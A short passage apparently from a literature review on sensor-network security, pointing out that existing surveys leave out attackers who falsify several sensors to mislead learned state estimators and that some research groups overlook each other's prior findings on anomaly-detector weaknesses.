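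The survey by Xiao and colleagues excludes the security of sensor networks and attacks that exploit a trained model rather than the sensor itself. The survey by Shlezinger and colleagues covers the estimator but not the attacker. Each choice is reasonable for a single survey, but together they leave out an attacker who falsifies several sensors to mislead a learned estimator.

The groups also do not always seem to read one another's work. Fang and colleagues write that they had not seen anyone discuss the weakness of anomaly detectors to trajectory substitution. That may well be true of research on state estimation, but Erba and colleagues had already demonstrated the weakness in industrial security.
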